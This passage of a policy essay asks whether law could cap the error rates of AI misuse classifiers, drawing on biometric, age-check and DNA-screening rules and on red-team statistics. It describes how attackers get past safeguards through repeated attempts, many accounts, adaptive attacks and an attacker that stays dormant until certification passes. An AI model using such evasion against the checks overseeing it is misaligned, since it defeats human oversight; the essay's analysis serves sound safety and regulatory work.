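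Another objection is that large companies may welcome strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The objection has some merit, because resident examiners and repeated red-teaming are expensive. A revenue threshold like SB 53's would protect small companies, but it would also exempt any that had a dangerous model.

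In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the companies' voluntary agreement "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. Complexity is a weak argument against outside testing of classifiers, although Trump has argued that advanced models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. FAR.AI tested four companies' safeguards by attacking them, and CAISI compared two versions of Fable 5's safeguards.

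The best argument against prescriptive rules is probably that they go out of date. If a 2025 law had required separate classifiers for prompts and answers, which was the leading design at the time, it would have locked in a system that used almost 30 times as much computing power as the one Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026. This is a good reason not to write a particular design into law, but a weaker objection to a rule about results, since a developer could meet that rule with whatever design worked best.

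### What a false claim could cost

Suppose a developer says its classifier stops 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, but its own tests show 90%.

| Instrument | When the false claim would be a violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
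| SB 53 | The claim is materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Broadly the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Executive Order 14409 | No rule of its own | None of its own |
| Joint Commitment | No rule of its own | None of its own |

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million under the European law, but at most $1 million per violation under California's. The threat of an investigation and bad publicity may deter such a company more than the fine.

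SB 53 also protects good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly measured 99% and later learned that its test was too easy would probably be safe in California, but might be less safe in Europe if the Commission considered the test negligent.

General laws cover some of what AI-specific laws leave out. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the speaker did not have to talk to the agency. An executive who lied about a classifier during the voluntary tests could therefore be prosecuted. A company that publicly promised outside audits and then skipped them might face a claim for deceiving consumers. Companies that sell shares can be liable for misleading investors, which matters more now that Anthropic has issued a prospectus.

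In addition to these penalties, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that companies supplying AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could be liable for resulting harm if they misrepresented their systems' safety.

Developers are probably more likely to describe a real figure too broadly than to invent one. Anthropic's 99% result, for example, covers a single technique, so a developer with a similar result would mislead people if it advertised that its classifier "stops 99% of misuse". The developer could avoid this risk by naming the test and stating what was counted, or by publishing no figure, since none of these laws clearly requires a public catch rate.

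## Has the law ever written an error rate into a rule?

The AI laws set no maximum error rate, and OFAC declines to recommend a match threshold. But a few other rules do contain numbers. The clearest example is a US rule on electronic prescriptions, which allows a fingerprint reader to mistake one person for another up to a specified rate.

### One false match in a thousand

Doctors who electronically prescribe controlled drugs such as oxycodone must prove their identity in two ways. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which regulates these drugs, lets them use a biometric, such as a fingerprint or an eye scan, as one of the two. The regulation (21 CFR 1311.116, *Additional requirements for biometrics*, eCFR) requires the biometric system to operate "at a false match rate of 0.001 or lower".

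A false match happens when the software decides that samples from two different people came from the same person:

false match rate = accepted comparisons between different people / all comparisons between different people

A false match lets the wrong person through, so it corresponds to a misuse classifier's false negative, even though it sounds like a false positive. The false match rate is calculated only from comparisons between different people, so it doesn't depend on how common impostors are, and a vendor can't lower it by counting honest doctors' logins.

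The DEA also specifies how to measure the rate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a DEA-approved laboratory with no interest in the result must run the test. The vendor hands over its matching software instead of its own scores, and the laboratory withholds the test data so the vendor can't tune its software to them. The test must include enough comparisons to support the measured rates with 95% confidence, and the results must be public.

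iBeta's *DEA EPCS Biometric Subsystem Certification Test Report* (2021) is one such public result, for an eye-scanning product made by EyeVerify. The laboratory warns that its results apply only to the configuration it tested, and that a modified system may perform differently. If a regulator applied the same principle to misuse classifiers, a developer would need a new test each time it retrained one.

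The rule sets no maximum for the opposite error, in which the software rejects the real doctor. A rejected doctor loses some time, but the DEA is mainly concerned with keeping impostors out. Anthropic made a similar choice when it accepted that it would block more programmers to stop the Amazon jailbreak.

Meeting the 0.001 limit is also little evidence that a system can resist deliberate attacks. Laboratories usually measure false matches by comparing samples from people who aren't trying to fool the software. Someone with a fake fingerprint could succeed far more often than one time in a thousand. The DEA addresses tampering through other requirements: the reader must be built into the doctor's own computer or kept with a computer in a controlled location, the software must check which device sent the scan, and any scan sent over an open network must be cryptographically protected.

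An impostor who relies on luck doesn't get many tries. If each finger had an independent 0.1% chance of matching the doctor's, trying all ten would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.999^10 = 1%

and the impostor would still need the second factor, such as a password. Someone trying to get past a misuse classifier can try thousands of different wordings.

Unlike sanctions law, the rule sets a number that allows for some false matches, so a vendor's system that passes the test and later accepts an impostor has not necessarily broken the rule.

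NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, which federal agencies use for online logins, also limit the false match rate. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, a draft of revision 4 lowered the maximum from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, partly because the technology had improved. NIST published the final revision, Choong, Regenscheid and colleagues' *NIST SP 800-63B-4* (2025), in July 2025. A year later the DEA rule still allowed 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate in NIST's draft. Numbers in regulations can thus fall behind the technology, and an agency can usually revise guidelines more easily than a regulation.

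Attackers also change their methods. Revision 4 adds requirements for detecting "injection attacks", in which someone feeds a fake image directly into the software instead of showing it to the camera. NIST had to add these separately because a lower false match rate would not have dealt with the threat. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has added injection attack detection to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

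### "Highly effective" age checks

The UK chose not to set a number for online age checks. Under the Online Safety Act, services that allow pornography must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children from seeing it. The communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Act and explains the phrase in Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance For Part 3 services* (2025). An age check has to meet four criteria:

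- Technical accuracy: it determines age correctly under laboratory conditions.
- Robustness: it also works in real use, for example in poor light or when a child tries a simple trick.
- Reliability: it gives consistent results based on trustworthy evidence.
- Fairness: it avoids bias, such as larger errors for some ethnic groups.

Ofcom lists false positive and false negative rates among the measures a service could use, but it doesn't say how low they must be. According to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online*, Ofcom has decided for now against setting a threshold such as 99% accuracy, but may add one as testing methods, industry standards and independent research develop. In *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance for the Online Safety*, PC Gamer complained in 2026 that a joint statement from Ofcom and the UK's data protection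 regulator still didn't explain how to assess the criteria.

*Meeting Ofcom's 'Highly Effective' Standard*, a blog post by Xident, a company that sells age checks, says Germany's youth media regulator sets exact false positive thresholds. If so, the UK's lack of a numerical threshold reflects a policy choice as well as the difficulty of measuring age.

The Act allows for some failures, because a service can conclude that children can't access it if they are "not normally able" to do so. Ofcom accepts that some children may get past a check, but it expects services to deal with workarounds that are easily accessible to children and that they might reasonably use, such as uploading a parent's ID. A similar standard for AI would be much more demanding, since the people a developer most needs to stop from making a pathogen may be trained biologists.

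Ofcom also recommends a "challenge age" for software that estimates age from a face. If testing shows that the software might estimate a 17-year-old's age as 24, the service can ask everyone who appears to be under 25 for a second check. This works much like Anthropic's safety margin, because both catch many people they aren't meant to stop. But a 22-year-old who is asked for a second check can show a passport and continue, while an ordinary Fable user whose biology question triggers the classifier gets a weaker model's answer.

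The Act doesn't count a user's own statement of age as age assurance, so ticking a box marked "I am over 18" is not enough. An AI user who writes "I am a vaccine researcher" offers the same kind of evidence.

Services can test their age checks themselves or rely on their vendor's tests, as long as they understand what the vendor measured, so two services could publish error rates from quite different tests. Certification can help a service show that it considered the criteria, but doesn't guarantee compliance.

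Ofcom has enforced the standard even though it contains no number. Xident reports a £1 million fine for AVS Group and more than 80 investigations. These figures don't show how many errors Ofcom would tolerate from a service that had installed a proper check and tested it carefully.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA screening resembles misuse classification more closely than biometrics or age checks do. Suppliers of custom-made DNA check scientists' orders for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. As *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains, the software compares an order with a database and flags matches above a threshold for review, while the supplier also checks who the customer is and whether the stated research makes sense.

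For years the US relied mostly on voluntary guidance. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that declared their own compliance, but President Trump rescinded it in May 2025. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) notes that nobody had established a formal method for verifying those declarations. An industry working group recommended a common test set in 2024, but the group's successor had not issued one by June 2026. One difficulty was that governments had not made clear which sequences screening software should flag, for example, whether to flag a sequence that codes for a protein whose function is unknown.

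Epstein and colleagues also describe a test that shows why "miss" can be hard to define. In 2024, researchers reported that 36 of 38 companies had been willing to supply disguised DNA from which someone could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. An industry consortium replied that the study was misleading because the companies knew the orders were connected with well-known MIT laboratories. The companies failed if the software should have recognized the DNA, but they may have been right to fill the order if their job was to decide whether this customer should have it.

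On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) through screening software that NIST has verified
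- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and attack the screening systems to see what gets through. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and become ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the researcher's whole institution. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes this as a move away from suppliers vouching for themselves.

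The 50-nucleotide threshold determines which orders suppliers must screen, but not how often the screening must succeed. NIST could add a minimum detection rate to its standards, and it would have a government list of sequences to measure the rate against. The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, so it is too early to tell whether this works.

Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* news report, welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but saw gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that someone could split an order among several suppliers, and that the policy doesn't cover privately funded researchers. Drew Endy of Stanford said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money for it. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded research.

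AI developers could face a similar rule without a new liability law. The government could require its grantees and contractors to buy AI services only from developers whose misuse classifiers NIST had tested. CAISI, a part of NIST, has already tested Fable 5's safeguards.

### What a 97% detection rate covered

AI has also made DNA screening harder. Protein design software can rewrite a toxin's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but might still work. In a 2023 pilot, Microsoft researchers and a colleague sent redesigned sequences for the toxin ricin to four DNA synthesis companies, and virtually all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025).

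The full study, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The researchers created more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening systems, heise online's *Study* reports. Thousands got through. Performance differed between systems, and *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* says that variants of certain proteins always got past at least one system. The researchers then worked with the software's developers on a patch. After the patch, the systems detected 97% of the variants on average, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

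The 97% covers only variants that computer models judged more likely to work like the original protein. This restriction is sensible because a broken toxin is harmless, but it means that what counted as a miss depended on a prediction. The figure is also an average across systems. Three systems that caught everything and one that caught 88% would average 97%, and an attacker who knew which system was weakest would order from a company that used it.

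In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 of the redesigned sequences into fragments. Two of the four patched systems still worked well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides. A third missed many of the dangerous fragments, and the fourth raised too many false alarms, although updated versions of both did better.

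The researchers scored each system with Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error in a number between −1 and 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are true and false positives, and TN and FN are true and false negatives. At 50 nucleotides, the systems scored between about 0.5 and 0.8.

A single score like this is convenient for comparing systems on the same test, but it would make a poor legal limit because it changes with how common misuse is. The invented classifier from the first section, which catches 90% of misuse and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests, scores 0.52 when 1% of requests are misuse but would score 0.88 if half were. Wittmann and colleagues used about five dangerous sequences for every harmless one, so their scores can't be applied directly to a supplier's ordinary orders, which are presumably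 almost all harmless. The DEA's false match rate doesn't depend on how common misuse is.

The follow-up is reassuring about current design software, but the researchers warn that better software could defeat screening that relies on similarity to known sequences. They think a supplier would probably also need to look at the customer and their other orders when screening short fragments of a heavily redesigned protein. AI developers face much the same problem when someone splits a harmful question into innocent parts.

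Publishing each system's score could also help attackers. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants policies and disclosures to leave criminals unable to tell which supplier might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic attack tests by 2030, which is an industry goal, not a detection rate each supplier must meet. The DEA can safely publish its test results because an impostor can't choose which fingerprint reader a doctor uses. Someone looking for help with a weapon can choose among AI models, so a regulator might prefer to publish only whether each classifier passed.

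### Error rates in court

American judges also consider error rates, but to decide whether to admit expert testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, and the manufacturer challenged their experts' methods. The Supreme Court held that federal judges must check whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the testimony. A judge may consider, among other factors, whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists accept it, and its "known or potential" rate of error.

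The error rate matters because an expert can sound equally certain whether a method is wrong 1% or 30% of the time. If nobody knows the rate, jurors can't tell how much weight to give the testimony. But the Court didn't set a maximum error rate. A judge can admit evidence from a method that makes mistakes, because the other side can cross-examine the expert and call an expert of its own.

A misuse classifier has no such check when it lets a request through. A 10% error rate might therefore be acceptable in testimony, which a jury can discount, but not in a safeguard that acts alone. *Daubert* would matter if an AI developer were sued and called an expert to testify that its classifier stops 99% of misuse. The judge could admit the figure because the test behind it was sound, and the jury could still find that the developer was careless.

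### Could a misuse classifier have a legal error limit?

The DEA's error rate works because the task is fixed, the test data are controlled, an independent laboratory runs the test, and attackers can adapt only to a limited extent. The other systems meet fewer of these conditions.

| Condition | Prescription biometrics | UK age checks | US DNA screening | Misuse classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
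| Fixed task | Yes: same person or not | Yes: under 18 or not | Partly: depends on a government list | Only for clearly prohibited requests |
| Agreed test data | Yes, sequestered | No common set | NIST still has to set the standards | No common set |
| Independent laboratory | Required | Optional | NIST will test | Available, but US law doesn't generally require one |
| Limited adaptation by attackers | Mostly, with other controls | Partly | Less so, because of AI redesign | No |

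A regulator could write a fixed list of some kinds of prohibited help, such as developing ransomware or producing a nerve agent, and measure how often a classifier misses requests for them. A fixed list would not work for requests to find software vulnerabilities if, as in Anthropic's policy, the right decision depends on what other models can already do. A legal limit on the error rate would therefore cover the clearest cases, and the ambiguous ones would still require judgment.

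The regulator would also need to supply the test data, much as the FCA did for sanctions screening, and keep it secret, especially since some of the material would be dangerous. Wittmann and colleagues let researchers request access to their sensitive data through IBBIS, a biosecurity organization, instead of publishing it. Experts would have to agree on the right answer to each test request. The regulator could drop the requests that experts disagreed about, but the classifier's measured error rate would then be lower than its error rate on real traffic.

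Independent testing is the easiest condition to meet, since CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI have all tested AI safeguards. Frequent retraining would quickly make their results out of date, but a laboratory could rerun a stored set of requests after each change, which would be far quicker than collecting new eye scans from volunteers.

The main obstacle is that attackers can adapt. Fable 5 would have met any error limit on an outside partner's fixed test of known jailbreaks, but the UK institute's experts developed a working jailbreak within hours.

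A regulator could follow the DEA by setting a maximum miss rate for ordinary attempts and separate requirements for deliberate attacks. For a misuse classifier, the requirement for deliberate attacks might be that skilled testers must spend at least a set amount of time or money to find a jailbreak. FAR.AI already measures how much they spend. A regulator would need to repeat the test regularly even if the developer changed nothing, because a jailbreak that takes experts a week to find today may take an AI system an hour next year.

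## How low would error rates have to be, and could testing prove it?

To cap a classifier's miss rate, a regulator would have to choose a limit and check whether the classifier met it. The right limit depends on how much misuse there is, which nobody knows. A test of reasonable size can show that a classifier rarely misses the kinds of requests in the test, but it shows much less about how the classifier will do against someone looking for its weak points.

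### One day on a large service

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day, and one in a million is harmful. Its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the legitimate ones. All four figures are assumptions, although Cunningham and colleagues measured a total refusal rate of 0.05%.

| | Harmful | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 50,000 |
| Let through | 5 | about 99.95 million |

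Only about 0.2% of the blocks are correct. Better detection would hardly change this, because a classifier that caught all 100 harmful exchanges would still block about 50,000 legitimate ones. For half the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of roughly 500, to about one in a million.

Whether 50,000 wrong blocks a day are acceptable depends mostly on what happens to the blocked user. If a weaker model answers instead, the harm is usually small. But the developer can't defend closing accounts or calling the police when 99.8% of blocks are wrong.

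The five misses matter more under strict liability. If each were a violation, the developer would commit about 1,800 violations a year. To expect only one a year, it would need a classifier that missed one in 36,500 harmful requests, or about 0.003%. A legal cap on the miss rate doesn't cap the number of harmful answers, because that number also depends on how common misuse is. If misuse were ten times more common, the miss rate would have to be ten times lower to keep expected violations at one a year.

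### Repeated attempts and bans

In the earlier example, an attacker with an independent 1% chance per attempt had a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. Now suppose the developer bans an account after five blocked attempts. The attacker succeeds only if at least one of the first five attempts gets through:

1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9%

Without a ban, the classifier would have to block 99.95% of attempts to get the same result. That means cutting its misses by a factor of twenty, which is probably much harder than banning accounts.

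But an attacker who opens 20 accounts gets 100 attempts again, and the chance of success returns to 63%. Anthropic has described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced the ones it lost. That network served companies trying to copy Claude's abilities, and a lone attacker would struggle to build anything similar. Still, bans limit an attacker's attempts only to the extent that identity checks stop the same person from signing up again.

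Bans also affect honest users whose work resembles misuse. If a toxicologist's ordinary questions set off the classifier one time in twenty, the fifth block will come after about 100 questions.

The 63% figure also assumes that attempts fail independently, which they don't. In the extreme case, a classifier might always miss one harmful question in a hundred and always catch the other 99. It would still block 99% of attempts on average, but asking the same question 100 times would work no better than asking it once.

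Real classifiers fall somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a Beta distribution to describe how the chance of success varies from one harmful question to another. In their model, the chance that all N attempts on a randomly chosen question fail is

β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+N−1)/(α+β+N−1)

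where α and β set the shape of the distribution. Each factor is larger than the one before it, because a question that has already resisted several attempts is probably one of the harder ones. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, values chosen for illustration, an attempt still succeeds 1% of the time on average, but 100 attempts succeed only 22% of the time.

This is good for the developer on average, but a few questions get past the classifier almost immediately. The average offers little reassurance if one of those questions is about a nerve agent.

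Feng and colleagues fitted the model to 100 attempts per question and used it to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack method could do worse than another on the first attempt but overtake it by the fifteenth, so a regulator that tests each question once could easily misjudge which attacks are most dangerous. The attempts in their tests didn't build on one another, so an attacker who learned from each failure might do better than the model predicts.

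### How many tests a low miss rate needs

If a classifier's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all n independent harmful test requests is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, a tester needs enough requests to push that chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Miss rate to rule out | Test requests needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
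| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.003% (one miss a year in the example above) | about 109,000 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the first three numbers and shows that public test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 questions, are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. A tester who allows for one miss needs more requests, with 473 required to rule out a miss rate of 1%.

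These numbers assume that the requests are independent, but test writers often produce many variations of the same question. Kaur corrects for this with

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of variations per family and ρ measures how similarly the classifier treats them. With families of 25 and ρ at 0.1, a test of 299 requests is worth only about 88 independent ones. A perfect score would then rule out a miss rate of roughly 3.4%, not 1%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but any such clustering weakens a clean result.

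Attempts in skilled red-teaming are even less independent, because each one depends on what the tester learned from the last. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. The 198,000 attempts in Cunningham and colleagues' test therefore can't go into the formula as n.

One good campaign can nonetheless be worth thousands of simple prompts. Suppose a red team finds a bypass 90% of the time when a safeguard is inadequate and 10% of the time when it is adequate. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the safeguard is inadequate fall by a factor of nine:

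(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

In Kaur's example, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 items to provide as much evidence. But if the red team also breaks adequate safeguards 85% of the time, its failure to break a system's safeguards lowers the odds that they are inadequate by only a third. To find out which case applies, a tester has to run the same procedure on a system with a known weakness. Kaur says developers routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

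Graders make mistakes too. FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares its automatic grader with human judgments, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the grader missed 21 of 85 harmful answers (24.7%). A test that relied on such a grader would overlook about a quarter of the classifier's failures, so it would need about 400 requests instead of 299 to rule out a classifier miss rate of 1%.

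### Looking for misses in real traffic

A regulator might prefer to audit the exchanges the classifier let through. In the example above, five of the roughly 99.95 million unflagged exchanges are harmful, or one in 20 million. An auditor who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a one in 2,000 chance of finding a miss. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 45 million of that day's unflagged exchanges.

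A clean audit is also almost no evidence that the classifier works. If the classifier had caught nothing, 100 harmful exchanges would have got through, and a random audit of 10,000 exchanges would still have found none of them 99% of the time.

A seeded test, like the one the FCA runs with synthetic names, avoids this problem. The auditor knows how many harmful requests went in, so the base rate doesn't affect the result. If the classifier misses 15 of 300 seeded requests, its miss rate on that kind of request is probably between 3% and 8%. The test doesn't measure how often the classifier misses kinds of misuse that the auditor didn't think to include.

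Auditors can also look where misses are more likely, such as among exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose a broad topic filter picks out 100,000 of each day's unflagged exchanges, including four of the five misses. An auditor who reads 10,000 of these a day will find a miss every two or three days, compared with one every five or six years when reading the same number at random from all unflagged exchanges. Because the auditor reads a tenth of the group, multiplying the misses found by ten gives an estimate of the group's total. This audit would not find the fifth miss, which is outside the group. A developer could reduce this problem by using several unrelated filters, but they would still not catch misuse that looks ordinary to all of them.

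### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have found ways to get more out of small tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. The researchers create a less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and sample from that version instead. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it:

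estimated rate = average of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

With 500 samples, this method can estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answer in 500 tries. The method covers only the questions the tester supplies, and it measures the model's answers, not whether a separate classifier would catch them.

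*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict what will happen when many more people use a model. It measures how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones to a much larger number of questions. This could help a developer that has tested thousands of requests and expects billions. But the method assumes that future questions will resemble past ones, which is more reasonable for accidents by customers than for deliberate misuse.

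A developer may also worry about kinds of failure that it has never seen. The classic Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind from the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

If 1,000 tests turn up 12 kinds of failure that each occurred only once, the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind is about 1.2%.

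Developers often check their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good, which makes ordinary confidence limits too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and this limit stays valid however often the developer checks. The developer chooses a tolerance, such as 1%, and tests until the limit drops below it. On real records of AI coding work, the limit was tighter than one from a Good–Turing method corrected for repeated checking.

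A rule could use this method to set when a developer may stop testing, without fixing the number of tests in advance. The method can also allow for imperfect grading and for test tasks that differ from real ones in known ways, but it assumes that the mix of real tasks stays fixed.

### Attackers choose their own cases

Suppose a classifier misses 0.1% of harmful requests, and a test on many thousands of requests has confirmed this. An attacker who works out what the missed requests have in common can send only requests like them. The miss rate for that attacker is then close to 100%, although the classifier hasn't changed and the test was sound.

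*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested a safeguard on 50 harmful prompts. A version retrained on earlier evasions identified 96% of the prompts, but its accuracy fell to 48% when the researchers optimized their attack against it. The original version dropped to 24%, so retraining helped but didn't guarantee protection against the next attack. The test was demanding because the attackers could see inside the system, which customers of a closed model can't do.

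*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defenses by adapting its attacks to each one. The paper argues that testing with fixed attacks makes building a strong defense look easier than it is.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a more general limit. Suppose an attacker can interfere with an AI system, stays inactive until the system has passed its safety test, and then begins. The evaluator sees exactly what an honest system would have produced, so no analysis of the test results can reveal the attacker. If nobody can revoke the certificate, the expected number of extra harmful events afterwards is at least

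H × (v − c) × (1 − γ)

where H is the number of uninspected uses after certification, v the rate of harmful events under attack, c the normal rate, and 1 − γ the minimum chance that an unattacked system passes. With invented values of 1,000 uses, a 50% rate under attack, a 1% normal rate and a 95% chance of passing, the attacker causes about 465 extra harmful events. A longer test doesn't lower this number if honest systems remain just as likely to pass.

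Singh studied robots and AI agents, not misuse classifiers, but a state that keeps a jailbreak secret until a developer has its license would benefit in the same way. This depends on the assumption that nobody can revoke the certificate. In one of Singh's experiments, continued monitoring with the power to shut the system down cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker knew how the monitoring worked. It also reduced the number of tasks the system completed.

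Statistical testing can still establish that a classifier reliably catches people who make ordinary harmful requests and give up when blocked, and that an update hasn't broken the classifier. For determined attackers, a developer needs evidence about how much effort a bypass takes and what happens after someone finds one.

### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might use that evidence to support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

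Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get answers to them, and the developer records how long each person takes to get each additional answer. Banning the testers would keep interrupting the test, so the developer just tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

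The next step is to estimate how much this delay reduces harm:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of people who attempt the harm each year, D is the damage from a success, f(t) is the distribution of how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards increase the time needed to reach a given chance of success. A person who needs r answers and can use Q a day would take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards.

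Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and can use four a day, which takes 50 days. If getting past the safeguards adds half a day per answer, the total rises to 150 days. Suppose also that 20 people try each year, that five would persist for 50 days but only one for 150, and that anyone who gets that far has a 10% chance of succeeding. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes from 0.5 to 0.1 a year. The developer subtracts the successes that would have happened without the AI and compares the remaining harm with a limit it set in advance.

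The developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on track to exceed the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices needed time to use the answers, so responding within a month was fast enough.

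This approach is more relevant than a miss rate because it connects the classifier, the bans and the repairs to the harm the law is meant to prevent. But many of the inputs are expert guesses. If three people instead of one would persist for 150 days, the safeguards in the example would leave three times as much harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and recommend choosing values that overstate the risk.

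Their argument also covers only novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on an attempt, so it doesn't apply to state weapons programs. It doesn't work well for harms that need only a few answers, since the damage could be done before the developer reacted. Google DeepMind similarly concluded in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

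### Which number could a law use?

| Metric | What it rewards | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on a fixed test set | Consistently catching known kinds of misuse | Train on similar questions or choose easy ones |
| Expert hours to a serious bypass | Resisting skilled attackers | Hire weak testers, limit their access or stop early |
| Time to repair | Responding quickly to reports | Start the clock late or fix only the reported example |
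| Expected harm, weighted by severity | Preventing the worst misuse first | Score misses as minor or choose optimistic inputs |

A classifier that blocked every request would do perfectly on all four, so any law that used one of them would also need a limit on false positives. Without that limit, the law would reward developers for making their products useless to biologists and security researchers.

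The miss rate on a fixed test is the easiest measure to write into a rule and to repeat after each update. A secret test written by the regulator would prevent most gaming of the test, but no fixed test can simulate an attacker who adapts.

Expert hours come closer to measuring that. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The UK AI Security Institute, where Davies works, reports a similar 40-fold difference between two models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but it also found weaknesses in every system it tested. Davies adds that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a rule would have to set a separate requirement for each subject.

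Test results depend heavily on the testers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's membership, instructions, tools and number of attempts can all change what it finds. Results also depend on chance. Cunningham and colleagues' testers found one serious bypass in 1,736 hours. If testers find bypasses at a constant average rate, that result is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 310 to 69,000 hours per bypass. A developer could therefore pass or fail a 1,000-hour requirement largely by luck.

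FAR.AI measures the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak, using an automated toolkit that runs the same attacks on every model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that finding a jailbreak that worked on every subject cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and that finding one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. Dollar costs are easier to compare across models than human effort. FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum check, not a certification, because experts can find many more weaknesses than the toolkit does.

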